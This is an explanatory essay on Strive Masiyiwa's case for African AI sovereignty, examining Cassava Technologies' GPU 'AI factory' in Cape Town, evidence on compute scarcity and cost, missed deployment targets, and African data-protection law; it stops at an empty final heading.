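# Strive Masiyiwa's case for African AI sovereignty and local computing power

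## Who Masiyiwa is and how he came to argue for African computing power

Strive Masiyiwa is a Zimbabwean telecommunications entrepreneur and the founder and executive chairman of Cassava Technologies, which sells internet connections, data centre space and AI computing power in Africa. Since the beginning of 2025 he has argued that Africa needs AI computing power located on the continent, that African data should stay there, and that Africans should build AI products as well as use them. Governments and companies elsewhere make similar arguments for "sovereign AI", roughly a country's or region's ability to produce and run AI under its own control. Cassava sells the infrastructure that Masiyiwa says Africa lacks, and buys the chips for it from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the AI chip market.

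### From mobile networks to data centres

Masiyiwa was born in 1961 in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. He went to school in Zambia and Scotland, earned a degree in electrical and electronic engineering at Cardiff, and returned in 1984, four years after Zimbabwe's independence. He worked briefly as an engineer at the state telephone company, then started an electrical contracting business. In 1993 he founded Econet Wireless to run a mobile phone network, but Robert Mugabe's government refused him a licence. He took the government to court, arguing that the refusal violated freedom of expression. The case took five years and nearly bankrupted him, but he won. The ruling ended the state's monopoly on telecommunications, and Econet connected its first subscriber in 1998. Masiyiwa left the country in 2000.

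Other networks followed. Cassava Technologies' *About Us* page lists Masiyiwa's start-ups and investments, including Mascom in Botswana, the Nigerian operator that is now Airtel Nigeria, and 2degrees in New Zealand. From 2020 to early 2022, he was the African Union's special envoy for its COVID-19 response. He now lives in Jersey and sits on the boards of Netflix and the Gates Foundation.

Mobile masts carry calls only the last few kilometres, and most traffic between cities and countries travels by cable. Masiyiwa built a second business, Liquid Intelligent Technologies (formerly Liquid Telecom), to carry that traffic. Its fibre-optic network is more than 110,000 km long, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). A third business, Africa Data Centres, runs the buildings at the ends of the cables, where other companies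 install their servers and pay for power, cooling and connections. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply. Capacity's *STANLIB wins approval for Cassava Africa Data Centres acquisition* (2026) puts the firm's three South African sites at 30 megawatts in total, with another 20 under construction. By comparison, Nanyang Technological University put all data centres in South Africa at 408 megawatts in March 2025.

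The Cassava group includes Liquid, Africa Data Centres, a payments business, a cloud and security business and, most recently, an AI business. Though its networks are African, its headquarters are in the UK, according to both the company and African Business's *Cassava and Nvidia to launch Africa's 'first AI factory'*. Cassava describes itself as a company "of African heritage". In February 2026, as Capacity reported, South Africa's Competition Tribunal approved a deal that gives the investment fund Stanlib Infrastructure Fund II a substantial stake in Africa Data Centres and joint control of it. Stanlib was also considering full control.

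Cassava Technologies launched its AI unit, Cassava AI, in August 2024, before Masiyiwa began arguing for African computing power. The unit had its head office in London. At launch, according to Billionaires.Africa's *Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies launches AI business unit* (2024), it had alliances with Microsoft and Google and offered systems integration and support, helping other companies fit AI tools into their existing software. Cassava came to own the machines that run AI only later.

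Hardy Pemhiwa, not Masiyiwa, runs Cassava day to day. Pemhiwa, who earlier led Econet for six years, is Cassava's president and chief executive and makes many of its public statements. His comments to newspapers and the company's press releases sometimes include statements Masiyiwa has not made.

### What a GPU does, and why people rent one

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far the output is from the wanted result, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers often take a finished model and train it a little further on their own material, such as clinic records or texts in Shona, a step called fine-tuning. Using the trained model is called inference. Training is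 a big job that eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as anybody uses the product. During inference the parameters stay fixed, and the computer works through the model again for each fragment of text (a "token") in its answer to a request.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the multiplications within a table can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few powerful units suited to long chains of varied instructions, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler units that carry out the same operation side by side. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but they also suit AI very well. Masiyiwa uses the jargon term "compute" for the processing power that training and inference require, which in practice mostly means access to GPUs.

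Small models run on a laptop, which is enough for plenty of useful software. But a start-up in Nairobi that wants to fine-tune a large model, or serve one to many customers at once, needs data centre GPUs. It can buy them, but they are expensive and need steady power and heavy cooling. Or it can rent them over the internet from a cloud provider, an arrangement called GPU-as-a-service. The start-up reserves GPUs, uploads its data, runs the job and pays for the time. The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called "hyperscalers".

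In principle, the start-up in Nairobi can rent from the same companies as one in California. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Train*, explain why this is harder in practice. African customers' payment methods often don't work with the cloud companies' billing systems, and exchange rates are so volatile that an hour on the same GPU can cost much more in local currency from one month to the next. They also cite strict national data sovereignty laws, which fragment collaboration between African countries. This obstacle is awkward for Masiyiwa's position. A local provider could ease the payment problems if it charged in local currency. It could do little about the laws, and one data centre in South Africa might be of no use to a customer whose government forbids the data to leave the country.

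TechCabal's *Strive Masiyiwa* attributes the phrase "AI factory" to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who uses it for a data centre full of GPUs and the accompanying software, where customers can take a project from raw data to a working tool. Cassava has adopted the phrase. Its older business, Africa Data Centres, runs conventional data centres, renting space to customers who bring their own servers. In an AI factory, Cassava buys the chips and rents out time on them, so it loses money if they sit idle.

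### The refinery and the panel

On 24 March 2025 Cassava announced that it would build what it called Africa's first AI factory. The same day, Masiyiwa explained how he had come to the idea in a long Facebook post, "Our leap of faith into AI compute for Africa". Dan-Awoh (2025) quotes the post at length in *Zimbabwean billionaire, Masiyiwa says idea to build Africa's 1st AI factory inspired*.

Around 2018, Masiyiwa had coffee in Singapore with Aliko Dangote, Nigeria's richest man, and Olusegun Obasanjo, the country's former president. Obasanjo challenged the two businessmen to "do bigger things for Africa". Dangote talked about his plan for an oil refinery, which he has since built at a cost of $19 billion. Masiyiwa was already building the Liquid fibre network, but he says he left feeling he ought to do more.

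Later (the quoted passages give no date), he attended a panel discussion where several speakers said Africa would only ever consume AI, because computing power cost more than the continent could pay. Masiyiwa thought of the refinery and reasoned that if Dangote could find $19 billion, he himself could surely find "a few billion dollars to get AI Compute started in Africa", especially since his companies already had most of the components. He put the idea to Dangote and to Benedict Oramah, president of the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank). Dangote told him that this was his field now, and joked that he should not forget Nigeria. Oramah promised the bank's support but said Masiyiwa would also have to look for money outside Africa.

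The panellists had said the cost was out of reach, but an African businessman had raised several times as much for another project. The argument is a fair reply to people who thought nobody in Africa could raise the money, but it doesn't address the separate worry that the money might not be recovered. A refinery sells fuel into an existing market and can run for decades. GPUs lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, and Cassava has to find paying customers before that happens.

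Renting out GPUs in Africa requires buildings with power and cooling, and fast lines to customers, both of which Masiyiwa had. Suleman, a Cassava executive, described the fibre, subsea cables, satellite links, data centres and AI computing to Billionaires.Africa (2026) as parts of one offer. But Masiyiwa lacked chips and cash, so his plan for African independence in computing relied on outsiders from the start. The chips would come from an American company, and much of the cash would also come from abroad, on Oramah's advice.

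Dan-Awoh calls the plan "Project Mufungi" and lists Afreximbank and Nvidia among its backers. But the remark Masiyiwa quotes from Oramah is a friend's general assurance, not a loan. The size of the project is also uncertain. Nanyang Technological University described a multi-billion-dollar deal with Nvidia, while TechCabal put the planned investment at up to $720 million. Cassava Technologies' press release, *Cassava to upgrade its data centres with NVIDIA supercomputers*, gives no sum and does not use the name Mufungi.

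Masiyiwa writes about ambition and money in the post, while the company promised in the release to keep data within Africa's borders and comply with local and global regulations. In his own statement in the release, Masiyiwa focused on scale. He said African businesses and researchers would no longer have to look beyond Africa for infrastructure, and that the work with Nvidia would strengthen the continent's "digital independence".

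### Davos, and an argument about money

Masiyiwa had stated his central claim in public two months before the Facebook post. On 21 January 2025, during a panel on digital inclusion at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he insisted that "compute for Africa will have to be in Africa", according to Digital Watch's *Reinventing Digital Inclusion / DAVOS 2025* (2025). Digital Watch paraphrases his reason as technological sovereignty.

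Masiyiwa had come to Davos to announce an initiative for Africa and AI, "a sort of Edison 2.0", in partnership with the World Economic Forum. It would succeed the Edison Alliance, a coalition the Forum had set up to bring affordable digital services to people without them, which had reported connecting 1.2 billion people, ahead of schedule. The new initiative was to bring in companies at the centre of AI development, help create African partners for them, and support entrepreneurs so that Africans would gain as business owners as well as users. He said Africans would lead it because African governments answer to African voters. He announced no data centre or chip purchase, so the initiative is separate from the AI factory, though the same conviction may lie behind both.

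Most of the obstacles he described that day were financial. "You do not fund startups with debt," he told the audience, as quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Strive Masiyiwa launches new African-led AI initiative in Davos*. Young companies need investors who take a share of the business, and in his view Africa had almost no domestic venture capital. He said Africa had the founders, but nobody would give them the $100 million or $500 million that an American founder might get.

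Another panellist, Rwanda's technology minister Paula Ingabire, also wanted wider access to computing power, but through regional and global partnerships. Robert F. Smith, a fellow panellist who heads the American investment firm Vista Equity Partners, said that many business uses of AI, such as handling property insurance claims, do not need top-end chips like Nvidia's H100. If Smith is right, a good deal of African AI could go ahead without an AI factory. This does not contradict Masiyiwa, since large-scale training and heavy inference still need the big machines, but it means fewer people need them.

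Since then Masiyiwa has made his case mainly in social media posts during 2025, at the Unstoppable Africa forum in New York during the UN week of September 2025, at the Africa Tech Festival in November 2025, and at Davos again in January 2026. In New York he announced that a network of AI factories was being developed, according to the forum's organiser, the UN Global Compact, in *Unstoppable Africa 2025* (2025). At Davos in 2026 he returned to the subject of capital, saying that the real difficulty was investment, not technology, and that if Western institutions held back, they "shouldn't complain when China does the investment", as GZERO Media reported in *Africa's AI future* (2026). He also cautioned the same audience against treating AI as a magic bullet, and warned of a "Three Mile Island moment", a reference to the American reactor accident of 1979, if leaders wait for a crisis before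 they act, in remarks that GZERO Media (2026) published separately.

### He sells what he recommends

Masiyiwa tells investors that Africa's problem is a shortage of investment in computing power, and his own company, Cassava, could receive some of that investment. In November 2026 Cassava was in talks with investors in the Middle East and the United States to raise as much as $1 billion, mostly for GPUs. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, took this from a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources. Cassava declined to comment, and the talks may not lead to a deal.

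Masiyiwa also has a commercial interest in foreign AI, though, because Cassava sells access to it. In October 2026 the American developer Anthropic chose Cassava as reseller for the African market, and Cassava offers Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, as DailyNews reported in *Cassava strengthens its African AI position with key Anthropic tie up* (2026). Pemhiwa said this was because customers want the best models first of all. The group therefore earns money both when Africans rent African GPUs and when they rent American models from an American cloud.

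None of this refutes him. After three decades building networks in Africa, Masiyiwa may well know better than an outside analyst what the continent lacks, and people commonly go into a business because they believe it is needed. But a seller has reason to overstate demand and leave out cheaper ways of meeting it, so his claims need support from people with nothing to sell. Some of them have it. Manouan and colleagues, who work at universities or independently, also find that African developers struggle to get computing power. There is weaker support for the claim that African customers will fill Cassava's machines. In December 2025, ITWeb Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025) reported little sign of much AI work being run in African data centres that year, and called Cassava's plan a bet on pent-up demand. Eleven months later, according to Popa's summary, Bloomberg reported that the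 Cape Town facility was running at full capacity.

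## The claim that Africa needs its own GPUs, and what has been built

Masiyiwa argues for African computing power in scattered posts and speeches, so a reader has to piece the argument together. In a LinkedIn post of March 2025, which OkayAfrica's *Africa Is Expanding Its Reach in Artificial Intelligence* quotes, he stressed "direct access to what we call 'compute'", meaning the capacity to train models and process prompts from within Africa. Without it, he feared, the continent would drop out of the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular name for the economic upheaval people expect from AI and related technologies. In a later post, which Bulawayo24's *Strive Masiyiwa among Times 100 AI Personalities of 2025* (2025) reproduces, he announced a business that would let anyone "simply rent compute time". In order, the steps are:

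1. Building and running AI products takes GPUs.
2. African developers mostly cannot buy GPUs or afford to rent them.
3. Unless they get direct access to GPUs on the continent, Africa will miss the next industrial revolution.
4. A shared facility in Africa that rents out GPU time gives them that access.

The first step is true of large models, but *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes a Kenyan company, Fastagger, whose models run on cheap smartphones. The second and third steps need more evidence.

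### How scarce GPUs are

In his keynote at the Africa Tech Festival in Cape Town on 11 November 2025, Masiyiwa described a meeting with Jensen Huang in Silicon Valley. "They" (presumably Nvidia) told him there were "only 80 Nvidia GPUs" on the continent, and he replied that he wanted 12,000, according to Mzekandaba (2025), in *Cassava's Cape-based AI factory makes headway*. Eighty cannot be the total number of Nvidia GPUs in Africa, because ordinary gaming computers contain them. Mzekandaba adds the word "available" to the quotation, so Nvidia may have meant chips that anyone could rent. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* estimates that Africa has roughly 0.2% of the world's AI computing power and about 0.3% of public cloud use. Africa is clearly short of machines by world standards, but both shares could reflect either low demand or demand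 that nobody serves.

Most of the evidence about individual developers comes from one survey by Zindi, a network for data scientists in emerging markets. According to ITWeb Brainstorm, the survey found that 1% of Zindi's members had GPUs on their own premises. Another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud, but only $1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on Nvidia's outdated A100 chips. That is about $17 an hour, which looks like the price of a server with several chips rather than one. The other 95% used laptops without GPUs, or Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines. Colab offers limited free use of modest GPUs, so some of the 95% have a little access.

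Newspapers tend to credit this result to the United Nations. Bulawayo24, for example, cites the UN Development Programme for the claim that just 5% of Africa's AI talent has the resources for cutting-edge research. The UNDP published the figure, but in a guest post, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (2024), by Alexander Tsado, co-founder of the advocacy group Alliance4ai, and Celina Lee, co-founder of Zindi. The 5% is evidently the sum of Zindi's 1% and 4%, so the "UN figure" and the Zindi survey are a single piece of evidence.

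The survey is also a weak basis for a statement about a continent. The 11,000 data scientists in Africa that ITWeb Brainstorm cites are the network's members, not the survey's respondents. Without knowing how many people answered and how Zindi chose them, the percentages describe Zindi's members at best. A network of this kind may include many students and hobbyists, who would not own a data centre GPU wherever they lived. Zindi also now has a stake in the matter. In May 2025 it signed a memorandum with Cassava that includes using Cassava's GPUs, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Zindi supports Cassava Technologies with 85k Zindians to showcase African AI innovation* (2025). The survey came out six months before that deal, so the deal did not shape it, but Lee is no longer an independent source on Cassava's claims.

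According to GSMA, a GPU costs about as much in Africa as elsewhere, but that price is 75% of a year's economic output per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenyan output per person is roughly $2,000, so the GPU in this comparison must cost about $1,500, the price of a good desktop graphics card. GSMA puts Nvidia's most powerful chips at up to $40,000, or about twenty years of Kenyan output per person. Import taxes in Ethiopia and the fall of Nigeria's currency make GPUs even less affordable there. The survey is weak, but the second step of the argument is probably right.

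### Access, location and ownership

The third step combines three separate needs: affordable computing power, machines located in Africa, and African ownership of those machines. The surveys and price figures support only the need for affordable access. A developer with $1,000 a month gains nothing from a nearby GPU if it costs the same as a distant one.

Some users have practical reasons to want the machines nearby. Olubayo Adekanmbi, who heads the AI company EqualyzAI, told OkayAfrica that anyone building a small language model for African speech has to send terabytes of audio and video to "a data farm in Ohio or somewhere in the US". On a slow or expensive connection, that takes a long time or costs a lot. He also mentioned latency, the delay while data travels. Latency hardly matters for a training job that runs for days, and a delay of a fraction of a second is tolerable in a chatbot,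 but it can spoil a spoken conversation. GSMA adds that only a handful of submarine cables connect Africa to the rest of the world, so a break can cut users off from services abroad.

But a data centre in Africa can be far from some African users. Cairo is about 7,000 km from Cape Town and less than half as far from Frankfurt, so for an Egyptian company worried about delays, a German data centre is a better choice than Cassava's South African one. Masiyiwa's five planned regional sites would solve this problem if he builds them.

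The case for African ownership has to rest on control over data and on who can switch a service off, because evidence about the scarcity and price of computing power does not support it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all investing in Africa, as Popa notes, and a Microsoft data centre in Johannesburg would serve Adekanmbi's purpose as well as one of Cassava's. Mzekandaba also lists Google and Nvidia among Cassava's shareholders, so Cassava is not wholly African-owned.

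There are also ways to widen access without a commercial AI factory. GSMA suggests that governments and donors provide cloud credits. The University of Cape Town is setting up a GPU cluster for African researchers, which it expects to be the largest at any African university (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). The cluster will be in Africa and an African institution will run it, but the British and Canadian governments are funding it through a joint £58 million programme.

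### Whether Cassava is cheaper

If affordability is the problem, Cassava's prices matter more than its location. Abudu and Awino, who work for Cassava AI, write that renting GPUs from African data centres lets developers work "more cost-effectively" than before. Cassava had not announced its prices as of December 2025, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Without a price per GPU-hour to compare with American prices, nobody outside the company can check the claim.

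The price of a GPU gives a rough idea of Cassava's costs. TechCentral, carrying a Bloomberg story of April 2025, put it at $45,000 to $60,000. If Cassava writes a chip off over four years, or 35,040 hours, and customers use it every hour, the chip alone costs $1.28 to $1.71 an hour. If it sits idle half the time, the cost per hour of use doubles. Electricity, staff, the building and interest are extra.

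Cassava can save customers the cost of moving data abroad, and perhaps the trouble of paying in dollars, but it has no obvious way to sell GPU-hours for less than a hyperscaler such as Amazon, which buys far more chips. African projects also pay more to borrow than their low default rates warrant, according to the World Economic Forum, which lists this among the reasons the shortage persists. *Africa AI push grows as Cassava plans massive data centre expansion* (Poddar, 2025) describes subsidised access for nonprofits and start-ups, which suggests that local machines alone don't make computing affordable for them.

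The Forum also says that a lack of skills leaves GPUs underused. This bears on the fourth step, because renting out GPUs helps people who already know how to use them. At the 2026 Africa Tech Festival, Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre, head of the African Union's African Peer Review Mechanism, said that 57% of the continent's schools have no computers. Tredger (2026), in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, reports her complaint that "we are failing to get the fundamentals right".

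### When Cape Town opened

Cassava first promised that its South African site would be "up and running" by June 2025, as Data Center Dynamics' *Cassava Technologies brings Nvidia-powered AI supercomputer to South Africa* reported. Hardy Pemhiwa, the chief executive, told Bloomberg it would have 3,000 GPUs by then and 12,000 across Africa in three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million. That sum is exactly $60,000 per GPU, so it may cover little besides the chips.

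No AI factory had opened by the end of June 2025, but on 10 September Masiyiwa promised "the first five regional AI factories within 12 months", in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco (Phathisani Moyo, *Cassava to build five AI factories within next year*, 2025). Twelve days later in New York, the date given for completing the network was the end of 2026, according to the UN Global Compact. In the November keynote, he said the GPUs were "already here", that workers were installing them outside Cape Town after 28 containerised shipments by air, and that Cassava was "already onboarding customers".

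Reports disagree about when the factory opened. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Cassava Technologies Launches AI Factory in South Africa, Plans Expansion Across Africa*, announced the opening on 18 March 2026. Her article follows a company statement, *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. In it, Cassava wrote that it "is deploying" the site, and further down quoted partners congratulating it on the launch. Seven weeks later Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, told ITWeb that the factory "goes live in Cape Town soon". He said a first batch of equipment was in place and more services would follow over four to six weeks. The March "launch" was therefore an announcement rather than an opening, since Suleman had no reason to understate his own company's progress.

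An outside record supports a date around the middle of the year. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers by a standard arithmetic test, placed the Cape Town machine 36th in June 2026. The machine uses Nvidia's H200 chips, and their number can be estimated from its total of 285,696 "cores". The ranking adds the cores of the ordinary processors to the 132 processing blocks on each H200. A server with eight H200s and two 48-core processors therefore counts as 1,152 cores, so the total equals 248 such servers, or 1,984 GPUs. Boyd Chislett, another Cassava executive, put the number at 2,000 in November. The site thus opened about a year late with two thirds of the promised chips.

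It was not the first to be called an AI factory either. ITWeb notes that Dell announced one with Nvidia in South Africa in 2024, and that the local firm Altron opened another in October 2025. Cassava's rivals have since moved to newer chips. Admire Moyo (2026) reports in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* that three companies announced a South African AI cloud in August 2026 with more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. They expect 7.2 exaflops (7.2 billion billion operations a second). That is nearly a hundred times Cassava's 78 petaflops in the TOP500 test, but the two figures are not comparable because the larger one only makes sense for much less precise arithmetic.

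Masiyiwa had probably agreed to buy the 12,000 GPUs he said he had acquired, and taken delivery of about 2,000. Mzekandaba writes of an agreement to purchase, and Cassava's plans and statements make it unlikely that the company had another 10,000 in storage. In the same month as Masiyiwa's keynote, Cassava was planning to raise up to $700 million, according to Poddar. In May 2026 Suleman called 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs an "aspiration" that depended on demand, investment and capacity. By November Cassava was looking for as much as $1 billion, most of it for GPUs.

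### Whether Egypt has an AI factory

In September 2026 several outlets reported a second site, in Egypt. Whitehead (2026), in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*, wrote that the two companies "have launched" it and were offering GPU-as-a-Service to government bodies and businesses. The companies' own announcement, APO Group's *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, also uses "launch" in its title, but the accompanying picture shows a signing. Telecompaper's *Vodafone Business and Cassava Technologies launch Egypt's first national AI factory* uses the more careful wording "have partnered to launch".

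Part of the confusion is that there are two deals, as TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* reports. One is an agreement between Vodafone and Cassava on the AI factory. The other is a joint venture with the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy Electric, called Africa Data Centres Egypt, whose data centre does not yet exist. The partners aim for 20 megawatts within three years and eventually 200, with about $200 million of foreign investment in the first phase and $1 billion at full size, according to tech.africa's *Egypt’s first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*. Business Times' *Cassava Technologies partners Vodafone and Elsewedy Electric* describes Egypt's "first sovereign AI data centre" as part of this planned project. In mid-November Popa still said Cassava was working on the Egyptian site. On this evidence, the Egyptian project consists of signed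 contracts and a plan, and Cassava's only working AI factory is in Cape Town.

The 40,000-GPU goal is newer. In *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026), Suleman discussed it as an ambition for 2030 and added that there was "no point in just having the GPUs for the sake of it".

| Date | Promise or statement | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | South African site running by June 2025 with 3,000 GPUs | Opened around mid-2026 with about 2,000 | Data Center Dynamics; TechCentral |
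| April 2025 | 12,000 GPUs in three to four years, for up to $720 million | About 2,000 installed; the deadline is 2028–29 | TechCentral |
| September 2025 | Five regional sites within 12 months | One site | Phathisani Moyo |
| November 2025 | 12,000 GPUs acquired for five sites | About 2,000 installed, all in Cape Town | Mzekandaba |
| May 2026 | Second South African site, in Johannesburg, with room for 20 megawatts | Proposed | ITWeb |
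| September 2026 | Egyptian data centre of 20 megawatts within three years; $1 billion at full size | Agreement signed | tech.africa |
| November 2026 | Up to $1 billion from investors, mostly for GPUs | In talks as of 17 November | Popa |
| November 2026 | 40,000 GPUs by 2030 | An ambition | Bannier |

### Who fills Cape Town

The Cape Town machines are busy, which is the best news for Masiyiwa. Bloomberg reported that the site is full, and Bannier cites Vinay Hiralall of Liquid C2, Cassava's cloud and security business, as saying that capacity ran out sooner than the company expected. Masiyiwa had written in 2025 that customers had "already pre-ordered most of our initial capacity", and implied that these customers were African companies and entrepreneurs.

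Most of the customers have not been named. Several of the known users are partners that have been promised access. In June 2025, Cassava signed a memorandum covering more than 3,000 members of the South African AI Association, according to AI Expo Africa's *Cassava Technologies partners with the South African Artificial Intelligence Association* (2025). By July, Bulawayo24 was describing this as "direct access to the infrastructure", although there was no infrastructure to use at the time. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged computing time for several of the charities it funds in eight countries, including Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, speaks of extending its partnership with industry through the site.

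Cassava is probably a large user itself. In October 2026 it began offering Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models as a locally hosted service, according to its announcement, *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. Companies that use the service are customers in a sense, though they rent a finished model rather than a GPU. Some of the capacity could also go abroad. According to TechCentral, one attraction of Nvidia was that Cassava could sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud clients worldwide. This is sensible business and protects Cassava from idle chips, but a site full of European training jobs would do little for the developers in Zindi's survey. There are only 2,000 GPUs, so two or three big customers could use them all. A breakdown of GPU-hours by customer and country would show who uses them, but only Cassava has those figures.

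### What five megawatts can do

Chislett told the 2026 festival that Africa needs "over 100 megawatts of capacity" to handle 40,000 GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. At this rate, the 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town need about 5 megawatts and 12,000 would need about 30. The 20 megawatts in Johannesburg would be enough for 8,000.

Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres in the United States, is on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly 200 times Cape Town's 5 megawatts. The gap in computing power is even wider if Colossus 2 has newer chips, which do more work per watt.

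The Cape Town site could still train a large model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B of 2024, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ a second, and training usually achieves around 40% of that. Two thousand of them would finish in about three months if no other customers used them. Fine-tuning an existing model takes a tiny fraction of this computation. The site also suits inference, because one H200 has enough memory for a compressed copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Cassava could run hundreds of copies at once.

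A frontier model, one that competes with the best in the world, is out of reach. At a ratio of 200 to 1, work that takes all of Colossus 2 three months would take about 50 years in Cape Town. Even 40,000 GPUs would draw only about a tenth of Colossus 2's power, and Chislett himself said that in the United States that number is "a very small component".

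## The claim that data and models should stay under African control

A site with 2,000 GPUs cannot produce a frontier model, but it can process a bank's or a ministry's files without sending them overseas. Cassava has advertised this from the start. In March 2025 it promised supercomputers and software "while keeping data within Africa's borders", according to ITWeb Africa's *Cassava to equip data centres with NVIDIA tech* (2025). Masiyiwa's own statement in the same announcement does not mention data.

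On 10 September 2025, Masiyiwa announced an expansion of Cassava's "Sovereign AI Cloud". Phathisani Moyo quotes him as saying that it "will allow every African country to have its own AI factory", and adds in paraphrase that the product is meant to address data sovereignty.

This is a much bigger promise than the one in March, because a Kenyan ministry's files stored in Cape Town would be within Africa's borders but not in Kenya. A joint press release with the consultancy Accenture, reproduced in Business Quest's *Cassava Technologies and Accenture Accelerate Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cloud Adoption*, also describes processing data "within national borders". But when Masiyiwa spoke of every African country, he had plans for five sites, and Africa has more than fifty countries. Unless Cassava or its partners build dozens more, "its own AI factory" must mean a walled-off share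 of machines in another country. Outside South Africa, Cassava has got no further than the signed agreement in Egypt. In 2026 it also launched a sovereign cloud for governments and a programme for mobile operators to resell its services, according to ITWeb Africa's *Cassava launches sovereign cloud for Africa’s public sector*. Resellers can bring in customers from countries where Cassava has no GPUs, but those customers' work would still run in another country.

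### A hospital in Cape Town

Data residency means storing and processing data within a given territory. Data sovereignty means control over data under the law of the country it concerns. Suppose a Cape Town hospital keeps its patients' records on local servers owned by an American cloud company. The records never leave South Africa, so the hospital has complete data residency. But as Tech Policy Press explains, the US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it. An American court could order the company to hand over the records, even if South African law forbade it.

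Encryption is a partial remedy. If only the hospital has the keys, any text the company hands over will be scrambled. Microsoft sells such an arrangement, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026). Encryption works less well for AI, because a model normally has to read a record unencrypted to summarise it. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, but African customers cannot rely on that. Meinhardt and colleagues take the promise as an implicit admission that American law still applies.

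Moving the hospital's records to Cassava would close American authorities' most direct legal route to them, because Cassava is not an American company. This is a better argument for Cassava than GPU prices, and the problem is common. Wisdom, Price and colleagues, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. But Cassava has its headquarters in the UK, so British authorities may have some power over it, and American courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

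It also matters who in Africa has control. A government that can block foreign courts from accessing data can often access it itself. Masiyiwa spent five years fighting his own government in court, and a Zimbabwean journalist might well feel safer with files stored in Dublin than in Harare.

### What the law requires

South Africa does not generally require personal data to stay in the country. Section 72 of its Protection of Personal Information Act lets an organisation send data abroad if law or contract binds the recipient to protect it adequately, if the person consents, or in a few other cases. Under a 2024 government policy, however, state data that bears on national security is supposed to stay in the country.

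Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 likewise permits transfers with adequate protection, but under guidelines from the country's information technology agency, public bodies are to host government data in Nigeria. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allows transfers with safeguards. However, under regulations from 2021, an organisation that processes data for certain purposes, including elections, public finance, and primary and secondary health care, must do so in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there.

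None of the three countries treats data held elsewhere in Africa as if it were held at home. A hospital in Nairobi that rents GPU time in Cape Town has to keep a copy of its data in Kenya and show that safeguards are in place, just as it would if it used a data centre in Frankfurt. Kenya's regulations do favour African countries in one way, by treating a country as safe if it has ratified the African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection. But South Africa was not among the fifteen countries whose ratifications brought the convention into force in 2023.

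Keeping data "within Africa's borders" therefore has little legal value for a Kenyan or Nigerian customer. Masiyiwa's version, with a factory in every country, would satisfy these laws, but Cassava can currently offer it only to South African customers.

### Models and African languages

Masiyiwa has said far less about models than about chips. At Davos he said he wanted Africans to own AI businesses, and in March 2025 he said African innovators could now turn "bold ideas into real-world breakthroughs". He did not call in either remark for Africans to train their own large models, or for AI that works well in Shona or Yoruba.

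Masiyiwa's company and colleagues go a little further than he does in his own statements, though he may agree with them. The phrase "local solutions to local challenges" comes from the unsigned part of the March announcement. Ahmed El Beheiry, Cassava's technology chief, used similar words when he launched the cloud for governments. Ziaad Suleman argued in October 2026 that Africa must invest in sovereign AI infrastructure to retain the value of its data and depend less on foreigners, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Africa Risks Losing AI Wealth Without Local Infrastructure* (2026).

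The case for work on African languages is good no matter who argues it. Models learn from text, and most African languages have little of it online, so models make more mistakes in them. Models also tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, and since providers charge by the token, the same question can cost more in Hausa than in English.

In September 2026 Cassava joined a global coalition that aims to bring AI to 3.4 billion people in their own languages. It was one of about 60 initial signatories, including technology companies, AI laboratories, governments and charities, according to Daily News' *Cassava Technologies joins global push to bring AI to 3.4 billion people* (2026). Cassava's most useful contribution would probably be GPU time for fine-tuning models on African speech and text, but it would have to free up capacity at a site that is already full.

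### Where Gemini, Claude and Nemotron run

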